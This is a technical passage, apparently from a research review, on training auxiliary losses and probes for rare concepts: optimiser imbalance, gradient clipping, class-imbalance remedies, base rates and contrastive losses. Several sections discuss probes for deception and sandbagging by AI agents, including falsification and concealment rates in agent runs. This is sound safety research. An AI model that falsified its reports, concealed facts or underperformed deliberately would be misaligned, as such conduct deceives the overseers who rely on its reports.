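To check that imbalance was the cause, they introduced it into a task where gradient descent normally does well. They took 50,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes and added 51,200 copies with small barcodes in the corner, which formed 10,240 new classes of five images each. On the barcoded images alone, gradient descent and Adam both reached negligible error within 200 steps. On the combined set, Adam learned both halves, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half.

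They attribute this to gradient descent scaling each class's gradient by its frequency π. In a simplified model, they prove that the loss on a class falls like 1/(πt) over time t, so a class a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times longer to reach the same loss. Sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient, reduces the loss exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on π. It resembles Adam and performed much like it in the experiments. Giving rare classes more weight, in proportion to 1/√π, also improved gradient descent consistently, but weights of 1/π didn't help on some problems.

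These results are encouraging for rare concepts, but the rare classes in these experiments were seldom missing from a batch. The gap between the optimisers also appeared when Kunstner and colleagues used the entire dataset for every update, so it isn't caused by rare classes missing from batches. Even in the GPT-2 runs, each batch had 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a token that makes up one in 100,000 would appear about five times per batch. A rare class then has a small gradient at nearly every step, and Adam can fully compensate for its size. A rare concept has a gradient at only one step in 16, and Adam then makes up for only part of the shortfall. Kunstner and colleagues didn't measure how sampling and imbalance interact.

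Together, the rare words also made up much of the text, so doing poorly on them visibly raised the average loss. If a model does poorly on only one example in a thousand, the average loss barely changes, so developers have to track the concept loss separately.

Later work supports the basic account in simple models. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that gradient descent scales badly with vocabulary size when word frequencies follow their usual distribution. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) analyses a small model in which the predictions for different words compete, which they do not in the linear bigram model.

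Other researchers have found that Adam still learns rare items less well than common ones, and that Muon can narrow this gap. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, giving the update a similar size in all the matrix's main directions, whereas Adam rescales individual parameters. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), models learned facts that differed widely in frequency. Muon did well on rare facts by 2,000 steps and had nearly finished learning them by 5,000, while Adam still lagged. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that small models trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent tokens faster with Muon than with Adam. According to *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026), the difference between the optimisers grows with imbalance in the data. On synthetic text, their gap in a measure of loss curvature rose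 from 0.63 on the least imbalanced data to 1.13 on the most imbalanced.

Muon might suit a concept that corresponds to a direction spread over many shared parameters, because Adam can't rescale such a direction separately. But these studies varied how frequent the training items were, and none added an auxiliary loss that is absent from most batches.

### Gradient clipping

Developers usually clip the gradient before the optimiser uses it. If the length (norm) of the whole gradient vector exceeds a threshold, the training program scales the vector down to that length. GPT-3 and Llama 2 were both trained with a threshold of 1.0. Clipping protects training from occasional bad batches, but a batch that contains the rare concept can also produce an unusually large gradient, which clipping would then shrink.

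Suppose the main loss has a gradient of length 0.5 in every batch, and the concept loss adds a gradient of length 4, at right angles to it, in one batch out of 16. The total length in that batch is about 4.03, so clipping to a maximum length of 1 multiplies both gradients by about 0.25. The concept loss appears in no other batch, so it loses three quarters of its influence over the whole of training. The main loss loses only about 5% of its influence, because clipping leaves the other 15 batches unchanged. If the concept gradient were instead spread equally over the 16 batches, with length 0.25 in each, the total length would be about 0.56 and clipping would never apply.

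Raising λ can't compensate for clipping, because the clipped concept gradient can't be longer than 1. A larger λ only shrinks the main gradient further in concept batches. At the same λ, clipping is more likely if the concept loss is divided by the number of concept examples instead of the batch size. Adam's rescaling cancels a constant reduction in the gradient for parameters that only the concept uses, but not for shared parameters. A developer can detect the problem by recording how often clipping applies in batches with and without concept examples, and could avoid it by clipping the two gradients separately.

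### Lazy regularisation in StyleGAN2

An auxiliary loss can work well even if it acts on only one step in 16. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. Their model, StyleGAN2, has a generator network that makes images and a discriminator network that learns to tell them from real ones. An extra penalty keeps the discriminator's output from changing too steeply when an image changes slightly. This penalty took a lot of computation, so Karras and colleagues applied it only once every 16 batches, which they called lazy regularisation.

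The change did not make the generated images worse. Their score on a standard error measure (lower is better) went from 4.39 to 4.38 for faces and from 3.04 to 2.83 for cars. Karras and colleagues then applied a new penalty to the generator in the same way, once every 8 batches.

They made two corrections. First, they multiplied the penalty by the interval k to keep its average strength the same. Second, they adjusted Adam's settings. The penalty had its own update after every k ordinary ones but shared Adam's running averages with the main loss, so a cycle now had k + 1 updates instead of k. To keep the learning speed and the decay of the running averages the same per cycle, they multiplied the learning rate by c = k/(k + 1) and raised β₁ and β₂ to the power c. For k = 16, this lowers the learning rate by 6% and changes β₂ from 0.99 to 0.9906. Because β₁ was zero, the penalty's gradient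 had its full effect in a single update.

Multiplying by k works in shared parameters if the enlarged gradient doesn't dominate v. If the penalty's gradient is normally a tenth the size of the main one, multiplying it by 16 raises √v by only about 4%, so the penalty keeps nearly all of its average effect. A developer can apply the same correction to a rare concept by dividing its loss by the expected number of concept examples per batch.

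The concept loss is harder to apply intermittently than the StyleGAN2 penalty. Karras and colleagues could compute their penalty on any batch, so they could keep the interval at exactly 16 batches and shorten it whenever they wanted. With random sampling, concept batches come at irregular intervals. The StyleGAN2 penalty was also averaged over a whole batch of images, whereas a concept batch usually contains a single concept example, so multiplying the loss by 16 also magnifies that example's peculiarities.

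## Does class imbalance spoil the features, the classifier or the penalty?

Class imbalance means that some classes have far more training examples than others. It can leave a model with poor features for a rare concept, so that the hidden states don't separate the concept from everything else. Even when the features are good, it can produce a classifier that uses them badly. And when a developer turns a classifier's score into a penalty, imbalance can make most of the penalties fall on examples without the concept. The evidence is stronger for damage to classifiers and penalties than for damage to features, which seem to suffer mainly when the data has too few distinct examples.

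### Remedies for an imbalanced classifier

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its class, often 1/π, where π is the class's share of the data. In the running example, one concept example would then count as much as 999 ordinary ones.

Oversampling changes how often examples appear. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give a general formula for the probability of drawing an example from class j:

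probability of class j = n_j^q / (n_1^q + n_2^q + … + n_C^q)

Here n_j is the number of examples in class j and C is the number of classes. Setting q = 1 gives natural sampling, and q = 0 draws every class equally often. Square-root sampling (q = 1/2) lies in between. In the running example, it would raise the concept's share from 0.1% to about 3.1%, or two examples per batch, and cut the share of batches with no concept examples from 94% to 14%. The drawback is that each concept example would come up about 31 times as often as under natural sampling.

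Focal loss shrinks the loss on examples that the classifier already gets right. If r is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, then

focal loss = −(1 − r)^γ × log r

where γ is a positive constant. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on each of 999 ordinary examples and 0.1 on one concept example. With the ordinary loss, −log r, the concept example supplies 19% of the total. With γ = 2 it supplies 99.9%. But focal loss also magnifies labelling errors, because a concept example with the wrong label looks like a hard ordinary example.

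Logit adjustment works on the scores (logits) that a classifier converts into probabilities. During training, the program replaces each class's score s_j with

s_j + τ × log π_j

where τ is usually 1. This gives common classes a head start of log(0.999/0.001), or 6.9, in the running example, so the classifier has to learn a higher raw score for the rare class. After training, the developer uses the raw scores. Alternatively, the developer can train normally and subtract τ × log π_j afterwards. For a probe with two classes, the second version only moves the threshold and doesn't change which examples score highest.

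Of these remedies, only oversampling brings the concept into more batches.

### Retraining only the classifier

Kang and colleagues tested whether imbalance damages the features or the classifier by training the two separately. One of their datasets had 1,000 image classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. They trained a whole network, then froze everything except the final classifier and retrained it, sampling all classes equally. The table shows accuracy in percent on a balanced test set. Common classes have more than 100 training images, and rare ones have fewer than 20.

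| Training | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, natural sampling | 65.9 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network, square-root sampling | 64.3 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Whole network, equal sampling | 61.8 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Natural sampling, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Natural sampling, then only the classifier retrained | 61.5 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

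The features from natural sampling were good enough to more than triple accuracy on rare classes, and they gave better results than features from any rebalanced scheme. Much of the problem came from the classifier's weight vectors, which were longer for classes with more images and so produced higher scores for them. Dividing each vector by a power of its own length raised overall accuracy to 49.4% without retraining. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) credits this work with introducing two-stage training for imbalanced data.

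A developer whose probe misses a rare concept should therefore refit the probe on a balanced set of hidden states before concluding that the model is at fault. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in a language model, though it came from a change of dataset rather than imbalance. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, was 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on sandbagging data reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play hidden states varied most, so the hidden states held the information, but the first probe had learned a direction that worked poorly on sandbagging.

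The image result may be too optimistic for safety concepts. A rare bird shares feathers and wings with common birds, so a network can learn most of the features it needs from other classes. Deception may share fewer features with ordinary text.

### Loss weights can wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that reweighting can lose its effect during long training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. They took a majority vote over random seeds for each of the 17 weightings, and 82% of the resulting models agreed on a typical test image. By comparison, runs that differed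 only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time.

A network that classifies every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by scaling up its scores. As it does, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss. Theorists had proved that in simple linear networks, the boundary moves toward the position with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, partly because they affect the width of that gap.

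The effect of loss weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but the result depended on the strength of the regularisation as well as on the weights. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, which loss weights did not undo.

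Pretraining is less exposed to this problem than a small probe is, because a language model trains on most text only a few times and never predicts it perfectly. A linear probe trained on a few hundred labelled examples, each a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, can almost always separate the training data perfectly. Without regularisation or early stopping, giving the rare class more weight may then have little effect on the finished probe.

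### Minority collapse

With severe imbalance, a classifier can lose the ability to tell rare classes apart. Fang, He and colleagues call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021). They studied datasets with several common classes of equal size and several rare classes of equal size, and defined the imbalance ratio R as the size of a common class divided by that of a rare one. The classifier has one weight vector per class. As R rises, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and above a certain R they coincide. For any given input, the network then assigns all the rare classes the same probability.

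Fang and colleagues predicted this from a simplified model before they observed it. The model keeps only the final classifier, treats the features below it as numbers that training can set freely, and limits the total size of both. When common classes dominate the average loss, the way to minimize it within these limits is to spread the common classes' vectors far apart and let the rare ones merge. Fang and colleagues proved that the differences between the rare vectors shrink to zero as R goes to infinity. Numerical solutions showed a complete merger at a finite R.

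They then trained two types of image network on two ten-class datasets, and the vectors for the rare classes merged once R was large enough. In another test, they kept the rare classes at five or six images each and raised R only by adding images of common classes. The networks did worse on the rare classes at R = 1,000.

Minority collapse requires at least two rare classes, so it can't occur in a probe that separates one concept from everything else, even at the running example's ratio of 999 to 1. It could occur in a single classifier for several rare types of deception, and using a separate probe for each type would avoid it. The collapse is also in the classifier's weight vectors, so the hidden states of the rare classes may still differ.

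### Concept frequency and separability

Features depend on how often a concept occurs in pretraining. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen factual relations, such as a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the subject's hidden state to the answer's. They tested whether editing the subject's hidden state with this map made the model give a different, chosen answer. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data.

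In OLMo-7B, good linear maps formed consistently once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in pretraining a relation reached the threshold. If a similar threshold applied to the running example, reaching 1,000 concept examples would take about 15,600 steps. But facts differ from behaviours such as deception, and the thresholds come from only three models.

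Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, changed the frequency of a concept directly. They began with a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four-dimensional hidden states, so the features' directions had to overlap. They measured a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Underrepresented features were more entangled than the rest, and adding data for them reduced the difference.

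They then pretrained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 0% to 25% of the total. Probes for toxicity on the model's attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average at 25% than at 0%, and more heads reached high accuracy. The difference was larger for steering, which shifts activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

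| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose with more, though it stayed below that of the model trained without any. Strong steering also hurt the 10% model's general language prediction more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concept frequency, because 4chan differs from filtered web text in many ways besides toxicity. The smallest addition, 5%, was also 50 times the prevalence in the running example.

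These results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that natural sampling gave the best features. But they rebalanced the data by showing the model the same rare images more often, whereas Li and colleagues added new text. New examples may improve features where repetition doesn't. If so, filtering a dangerous topic out of the pretraining data could also make the topic harder to detect or steer later.

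A rare concept can also be lost from the tool that reads the hidden states. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,768 directions to describe the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token, the program passed only the 16 highest-scoring directions to a second model, which used them to predict the text that followed. Directions outside the top 16 got no gradient from that prediction, so a rarely selected direction had little chance to improve. After 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the directions had stopped being active. Directions that were active more often generally had clearer meanings.

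Huang and colleagues fixed this with an auxiliary loss. It applies to directions W_i that haven't been active in the last million tokens. For each hidden state a, the program picks the 500 of these directions that come closest to being active, and adds

−(ε/500) × (sum of W_i · a over those 500 directions)

with ε = 0.0001, which pulls them toward a. This kept over 90% of the directions active. The loss can use any text, so it has no empty batches. But it revives a direction by pulling it toward whatever text is present, which may have nothing to do with the concept that the dictionary lost.

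### Most penalties can fall on the wrong examples

A probe can be accurate and still make a poor penalty for a rare concept. Suppose that it flags 99% of concept examples and 1% of other examples. Among 100,000 training examples at p = 0.001, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 concept examples, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 others. In general,

share of flags that are right = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

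where t is the share of concept examples that the probe catches and f is its false-alarm rate. Here the result is 99/1,098, or 9%, so about 91% of the examples that the probe penalises don't contain the concept.

In the running example, 47% of batches would contain at least one false alarm, while only 6.2% contain the concept. The penalty is therefore often active in batches without the concept, where it acts only on ordinary text. If the penalty rises linearly above the threshold, its gradient pushes the hidden state of every flagged example equally hard against the probe direction. Most of that gradient would change how the model represents text that only resembles the concept.

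A higher threshold reduces false alarms. To make half of the flags correct while catching 99% of concept examples, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To make 90% of them correct, it would need a rate of about 0.01%. Real deception probes can lose much of their sensitivity well before their false-alarm rate gets that low.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested such probes on AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken tools. Their probe for falsification, where an agent explicitly claims something that the record of its actions contradicts, had an AUROC of 0.979. The last column of the table shows this probe's error rates applied to the running example.

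| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught | Share of flags that would be right at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold hardly helps, because it removes true detections about as fast as false alarms. With only 37 positives, the rates are rough estimates. The last column also makes the probe look better than it is, because it counts each run as one example. Runs averaged 16 turns, and each turn is another chance for a false alarm.

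Alternatively, a developer can apply the penalty only to examples that carry a concept label. This prevents false alarms on ordinary text, but the penalty is then inactive in every batch without a labeled example. The base-rate problem also moves to the labeling step, as with the hazardous-biology classifier whose flags were right only 44% of the time. A probe that takes little compute could select candidates for a slower, more accurate judge. In the calculation above, the judge would check only 1,098 of the 100,000 examples.

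The penalty also works better on data where the concept is common. Zhang and colleagues' judge found deception in 24.8% of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro on which it reached a verdict, and in 1.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra. A probe with t = 99% and f = 1% would be right about 97% of the time on the first set of runs and 64% of the time on the second. A penalty that succeeds in making a model more honest therefore becomes less precise as training goes on, even if the probe's error rates stay the same. (In practice they may change too, because the probe ages as the model's hidden states move.)

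### Training data for deception probes

Probes need positive examples, and some kinds of deception are very rare even in tests designed to provoke them. Across nine models, Zhang and colleagues' judge identified 343 runs with falsification, 69 with concealment (leaving out a known, important fact) and only 2 with equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). To get more examples of the last two, they wrote 12 scenario templates, which Gemini 3.8 Flash used to generate pairs of deceptive and honest dialogues with simulated tool results and the relevant passages marked. The researchers then ran the real and synthetic text through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a separate probe on its hidden states for each type of deception.

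On real Gemini runs, a detector that combined the three probes had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 36% of deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn. In the test set, 37 of the 39 deceptive runs involved falsification, so the results can hardly show whether the synthetic dialogues helped with concealment or equivocation. The probes were also applied to the hidden states of a model processing another model's words, so they may detect signs of deception in the text rather than a model's own intention to deceive.

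In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used training data without any real deception. They gave Gemma 2 9B the start of a factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. Both cases used the same statement, so the probe couldn't rely on its content. This method produces equal numbers of positives and negatives with very little effort.

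These probes transferred unevenly to ten datasets of model-written deception. The standard instructions gave a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. By contrast, probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The choice of instruction explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%.

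The standard probe's errors matter if it is used for a penalty. It flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer given when the model played a company spokesperson with a reason to lie. On one set of questions about facts the model knew, the probe's AUC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A penalty based on that probe would have discouraged honesty on those questions. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure had an AUC of 0.697 on the same set.

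Yoo and Skapars found similar variation with their role-play probe. It scored 0.606 on sandbagging, 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading, and 0.874 on denials of the trading under questioning. They then looked for a small set of directions in the role-play hidden states on which a probe would transfer better. When they used labelled examples from the new dataset to guide the search, 8 to 15 directions were enough to raise the scores on the two harder datasets by 0.22 and 0.23. Without such examples, they had a language model describe each direction and rate how general it seemed. Keeping only the highest-rated directions closed 78% of the gap for insider-trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging.

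## What happens to losses that compare examples within a batch?

Unlike a probe, which scores one example at a time, a contrastive loss compares examples, pulling the vectors of related examples together and pushing unrelated ones apart. A developer might use one to give all deceptive text similar hidden states, distinct from those of honest text. The loss only compares examples within a batch, so it can bring concept examples together only when a batch contains at least two of them. When the concept is rare, far fewer batches contain two examples than contain one.

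### How contrastive losses work

In contrastive learning, an encoder network turns each example into a vector z, usually rescaled to length one. The similarity of two examples is the dot product of their vectors, which lies between −1 and 1 when the vectors have length one. Each example has a positive, a partner that should be similar to it. For an unlabelled image, the positive is usually a second version of the same image with a different crop or colours. For a question in a search engine, it is a passage that answers the question. The other examples in the batch serve as negatives.

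The most common loss of this kind is InfoNCE. For example i, it is

InfoNCE loss = −log [ exp(z_i · z_i⁺ / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]

where z_i⁺ is the positive, the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and the temperature τ is a small constant such as 0.1. The loss is low when the positive is much more similar to the example than any negative is. As *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, a batch of B questions with their passages gives each question B − 1 negatives at almost no cost, because the encoder has to process those passages anyway.

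Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, derive the gradient. Gradient descent moves z_i in the direction

z_i⁺ − Σ_j w_j z_j

where w_j is example j's share of the sum in the loss. The vector therefore moves toward its positive and away from a weighted average of everything it is compared with. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8, all 63 negatives have a similarity of 0, and τ is 0.1. The positive's share is then 98%, so the net pull toward it has a weight of only 2%. If one of the negatives is replaced by an example with a similarity of 0.7, that weight rises to 28%. Swapping one other example in the batch has made the pull about 13 times stronger.

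*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) extends the method to labelled data by treating all examples with the same label as positives:

supervised contrastive loss = −1/(n − 1) × Σ_p log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ]

Here n is the number of examples in the batch that share i's label, p runs over the other n − 1 of them, and k runs over the whole batch except i. If n is 1, the formula divides by zero. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets the loss for that class to zero in such a batch.

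### How often two concept examples meet

With independent draws, the probability that a batch has at least two concept examples is

P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^B − pB(1 − p)^(B−1)

In the running example this is 1 − 0.9380 − 0.0601, or about 0.2%, which is one batch in roughly 520.

| Batch size B (p = 0.001) | At least one concept example | At least two | Mean gap between batches with two |
|---|---|---|---|
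| 8 | 0.8% | 0.003% | 36,000 steps |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.2% | 520 steps |
| 256 | 23% | 2.8% | 36 steps |
| 1,024 | 64% | 27% | 4 steps |

While p × B is small, doubling the batch size roughly quadruples the share of batches with at least two concept examples. Splitting a batch into groups that are compared separately makes such pairs rarer. If eight devices each compare only their own eight examples, two concept examples are compared in about one step in 4,500.

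Even a long run makes few of the possible comparisons between concept examples. A dataset of 64,000 examples at this prevalence has 64 concept examples, which form 2,016 pairs. Each pass through the data compares about two of those pairs, so any given pair is compared about once in 1,000 passes.

A common workaround is to add an altered copy of every example to the batch, so that each has at least one partner. Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) call this batch duplication in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*. It makes the loss well defined, but a lone concept example is then paired only with its own copy. The model learns that a deceptive passage resembles its own paraphrase, but not what different deceptive passages have in common. The lone example still acts as a negative for the other 63, so the loss separates it from ordinary text. Developers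 can also compare it with hidden states saved from earlier batches, though these go out of date as the model changes.

### Are larger batches better?

The preference for very large batches goes back to SimCLR, an image-learning method from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The paper tested batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Every image appeared in two versions, so each positive pair had 16,382 negatives at the largest size. SimCLR did better with larger batches, and many later methods used them too.

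Researchers disagree about why larger batches help. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) describes the usual explanation, that larger batches supply more and better negatives. It also cites an experiment in which models did better with only a few negatives per example, which suggests that batch size matters apart from the number of negatives. Another explanation is that small batches bias the gradient. InfoNCE takes the logarithm of a sum over the batch, so, as with the load-balancing loss, its average over small batches differs from its value on the full dataset. *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposed an objective over the whole dataset and a way to train on it without large batches.

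Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed the shared sum. Their model, SigLIP, learns to match images with captions. For every pairing of an image with a caption in the batch, it computes a score s = t × similarity + b, where t and b are learned. The loss for each pair is log(1 + e^(−ys)), as in fitting a linear probe, where y is +1 if the image and caption belong together and −1 otherwise. A pair's loss doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch.

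The sigmoid loss did much better than the standard one at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed at larger sizes. Zhai and colleagues tested batch sizes up to a million, but the gains levelled off at around 32,000. When they trained both networks from scratch, the sigmoid loss did best at 32,000 and the standard loss at 98,000, and both did worse at 307,000. In a version covering over 100 languages, average retrieval accuracy fell from 34.9% at 32,000 to 32.7% at 240,000.

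Zhai and colleagues also tested whether it matters that negatives far outnumber positives, and found that the imbalance itself did little harm. A batch of about 16,000 examples has about 268 million mismatched pairs and only 16,000 matched ones. Discarding negatives at random to even out the numbers made the model worse. Keeping only the hardest negatives, those with the highest loss, almost preserved its quality, while keeping only the easiest failed completely.

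Recent results at smaller batch sizes are mixed:

- *Concrete Jungle* (2026) reports that cutting the batch size from 1,024 to 256 lowered an image-text model's general visual performance by about 2% in relative terms.
- In *Graph Data Augmentation via Contrastive Generator Inversion (DCBA)* (2026), doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 improved most results after 20 passes through the data, but the advantage had largely disappeared after 50.
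- *Learning by Shifting* (2026) tested sensor recordings of human activities. Accuracy on most datasets peaked at a batch size of 128 or 256. On one it fell from 90.3% at 128 to 84.6% at 512, probably because larger batches contained more recordings of the same activity, which the loss wrongly treated as negatives.
- *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) found that more negatives usually helped when the largest class was 50 or 100 times the size of the smallest.

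These studies mostly concern the supply of negatives, and a rare concept has plenty of those. In the running example, a concept example usually shares its batch with 63 ordinary examples and no other example of the concept to pair with. The batch size at which SigLIP levels off is therefore a poor guide to how large a batch a rare concept needs.

### Gradient caching

Large batches need a lot of memory, and ordinary gradient accumulation doesn't help with a contrastive loss. If a program splits 128 questions into 16 groups of eight, each question is compared only with passages in its own group. Gao and colleagues solved this with gradient caching, which has four steps:

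1. The program runs the encoder on the whole batch, a few examples at a time, and keeps only the final vectors.
2. It computes the loss from all the vectors together, along with the gradient for each vector, and stores these gradients.
3. It runs the encoder again on a few examples at a time, uses the stored gradients to compute gradients for the parameters, and adds them up.
4. It updates the parameters once.

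The result is exactly the full-batch gradient. This works because the loss depends on the examples only through their vectors, which take up much less memory than the encoder's intermediate results.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on a system that finds passages to answer questions. They used a single consumer graphics card, which could train on only eight questions at once. The table shows how often a correct passage was among the top results.

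| Training method | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 8 | 59.3% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| 16 groups of 8, ordinary accumulation | 64.3% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Batches of 128, gradient caching | 68.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Batches of 512, gradient caching | 68.3% | 79.9% | 86.6% |

Caching took about 20% more time than ordinary accumulation. Developers still use it, for instance to train the product-search model in *AFMRL* (2026).

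The same technique should work for any auxiliary loss that depends only on hidden states, including one based on the average hidden state of the concept examples. In the running example, comparing 1,024 examples at a time instead of 64 would produce about 16 times as many concept pairs from the same data, but the model would get one update where it previously got 16.

### One rare class and one common class

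A monitor for a single concept has two classes, the concept and everything else. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) studied supervised contrastive learning in this setting. They built three datasets from nature photographs: one of two plant groups, one of bees and wasps, and one of hoofed animals and carnivores. In each, they made one class 50%, 5% or 1% of the images while keeping the total number of images constant. They trained an image network from scratch with batches of 256, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier on a small balanced set. The test set was also balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

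The table averages accuracy over the three datasets. "Weighted classifier" means ordinary training with more weight on the rare class.

| Method | 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 78.1 | 62.2 | 60.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 89.3 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| At most three positives per image | 87.4 | 81.8 | 75.2 |
| The same, with preset class targets | 88.0 | 81.8 | 74.6 |
| Balanced contrastive | 91.6 | 80.5 | 68.5 |
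| Supervised Prototypes | 90.3 | 83.0 | 76.7 |
| Supervised Minority | – | 83.5 | 79.8 |

Supervised contrastive learning was clearly better than the weighted classifier on balanced data, but it was close to guessing when the minority class made up 1% of the data. In one passage, Mildenberger and colleagues say the weighted classifier overtakes it at a minority share of about 20%, and in another they say this happens between 7.5% and 10%.

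When the classes were highly imbalanced, the network produced almost the same vector for nearly all images. Standard measures did not reveal this because they give better scores when distances within a class are small, and those distances were close to zero. A new measure, based on how many of an image's nearest neighbours share its class, showed that the two classes were almost evenly mixed.

The collapse comes from the gradient of the supervised contrastive loss, which moves an example toward the average of its positives and away from a weighted average of everything in the batch. When 99% of the batch belongs to the common class, these two averages are nearly the same for a common example, so the two forces almost cancel. The problem is worse at the start of training because an untrained network gives all images nearly identical vectors, with an average similarity of about 0.998.

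The loss has a good solution that training fails to reach. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) worked out which arrangements of examples minimize such losses if the encoder can place examples anywhere. With two classes, the best arrangement puts them at opposite points, however rare one of them is. With three or more classes, one of them common and the rest equally rare, the rare classes merge into one point once the common class exceeds about 93% of the data. This is the contrastive counterpart of the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues found in classifiers.

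Mildenberger and colleagues proposed two remedies. Supervised Minority uses labels only for the rare class. Each common image has just one positive, an altered copy of itself, so the loss doesn't pull different common images together. On the insect dataset at 5%, accuracy was 84.1% with labels used for none of the common images, 80.5% with labels used for 90% of them, and 62.6% with labels used for all of them. Supervised Prototypes places two fixed points at opposite ends of the space and pulls each image toward the point for its class, but only while their similarity is 0.5 or less. On heart scans where 4% of patients had an infarction, the two remedies reached AUCs of 0.777 and 0.779, compared with 0.619 for supervised contrastive learning and 0.724 for the weighted classifier.

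Larger batches made all of these methods slightly worse, since they add more positives for the common class. This contradicts the usual advice to use larger batches for contrastive learning.

The experiments test class imbalance more than the complete absence of a class. With a minority share of 1% and a batch size of 256, about 8% of batches have no rare image and about 73% have at least two. In the running example, 94% of batches contain only ordinary text. If a developer treats ordinary text as a class of its own, every example in such a batch is a positive for every other. The loss is then lowest when all the examples are equally similar to one another, and with more examples than dimensions, the only way to achieve this in every batch is to give them all the same vector. The loss therefore still trains the model on batches without the concept, and it pushes the model to erase differences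 between ordinary texts that it needs for the main loss. Giving a class label only to examples of the concept avoids this.

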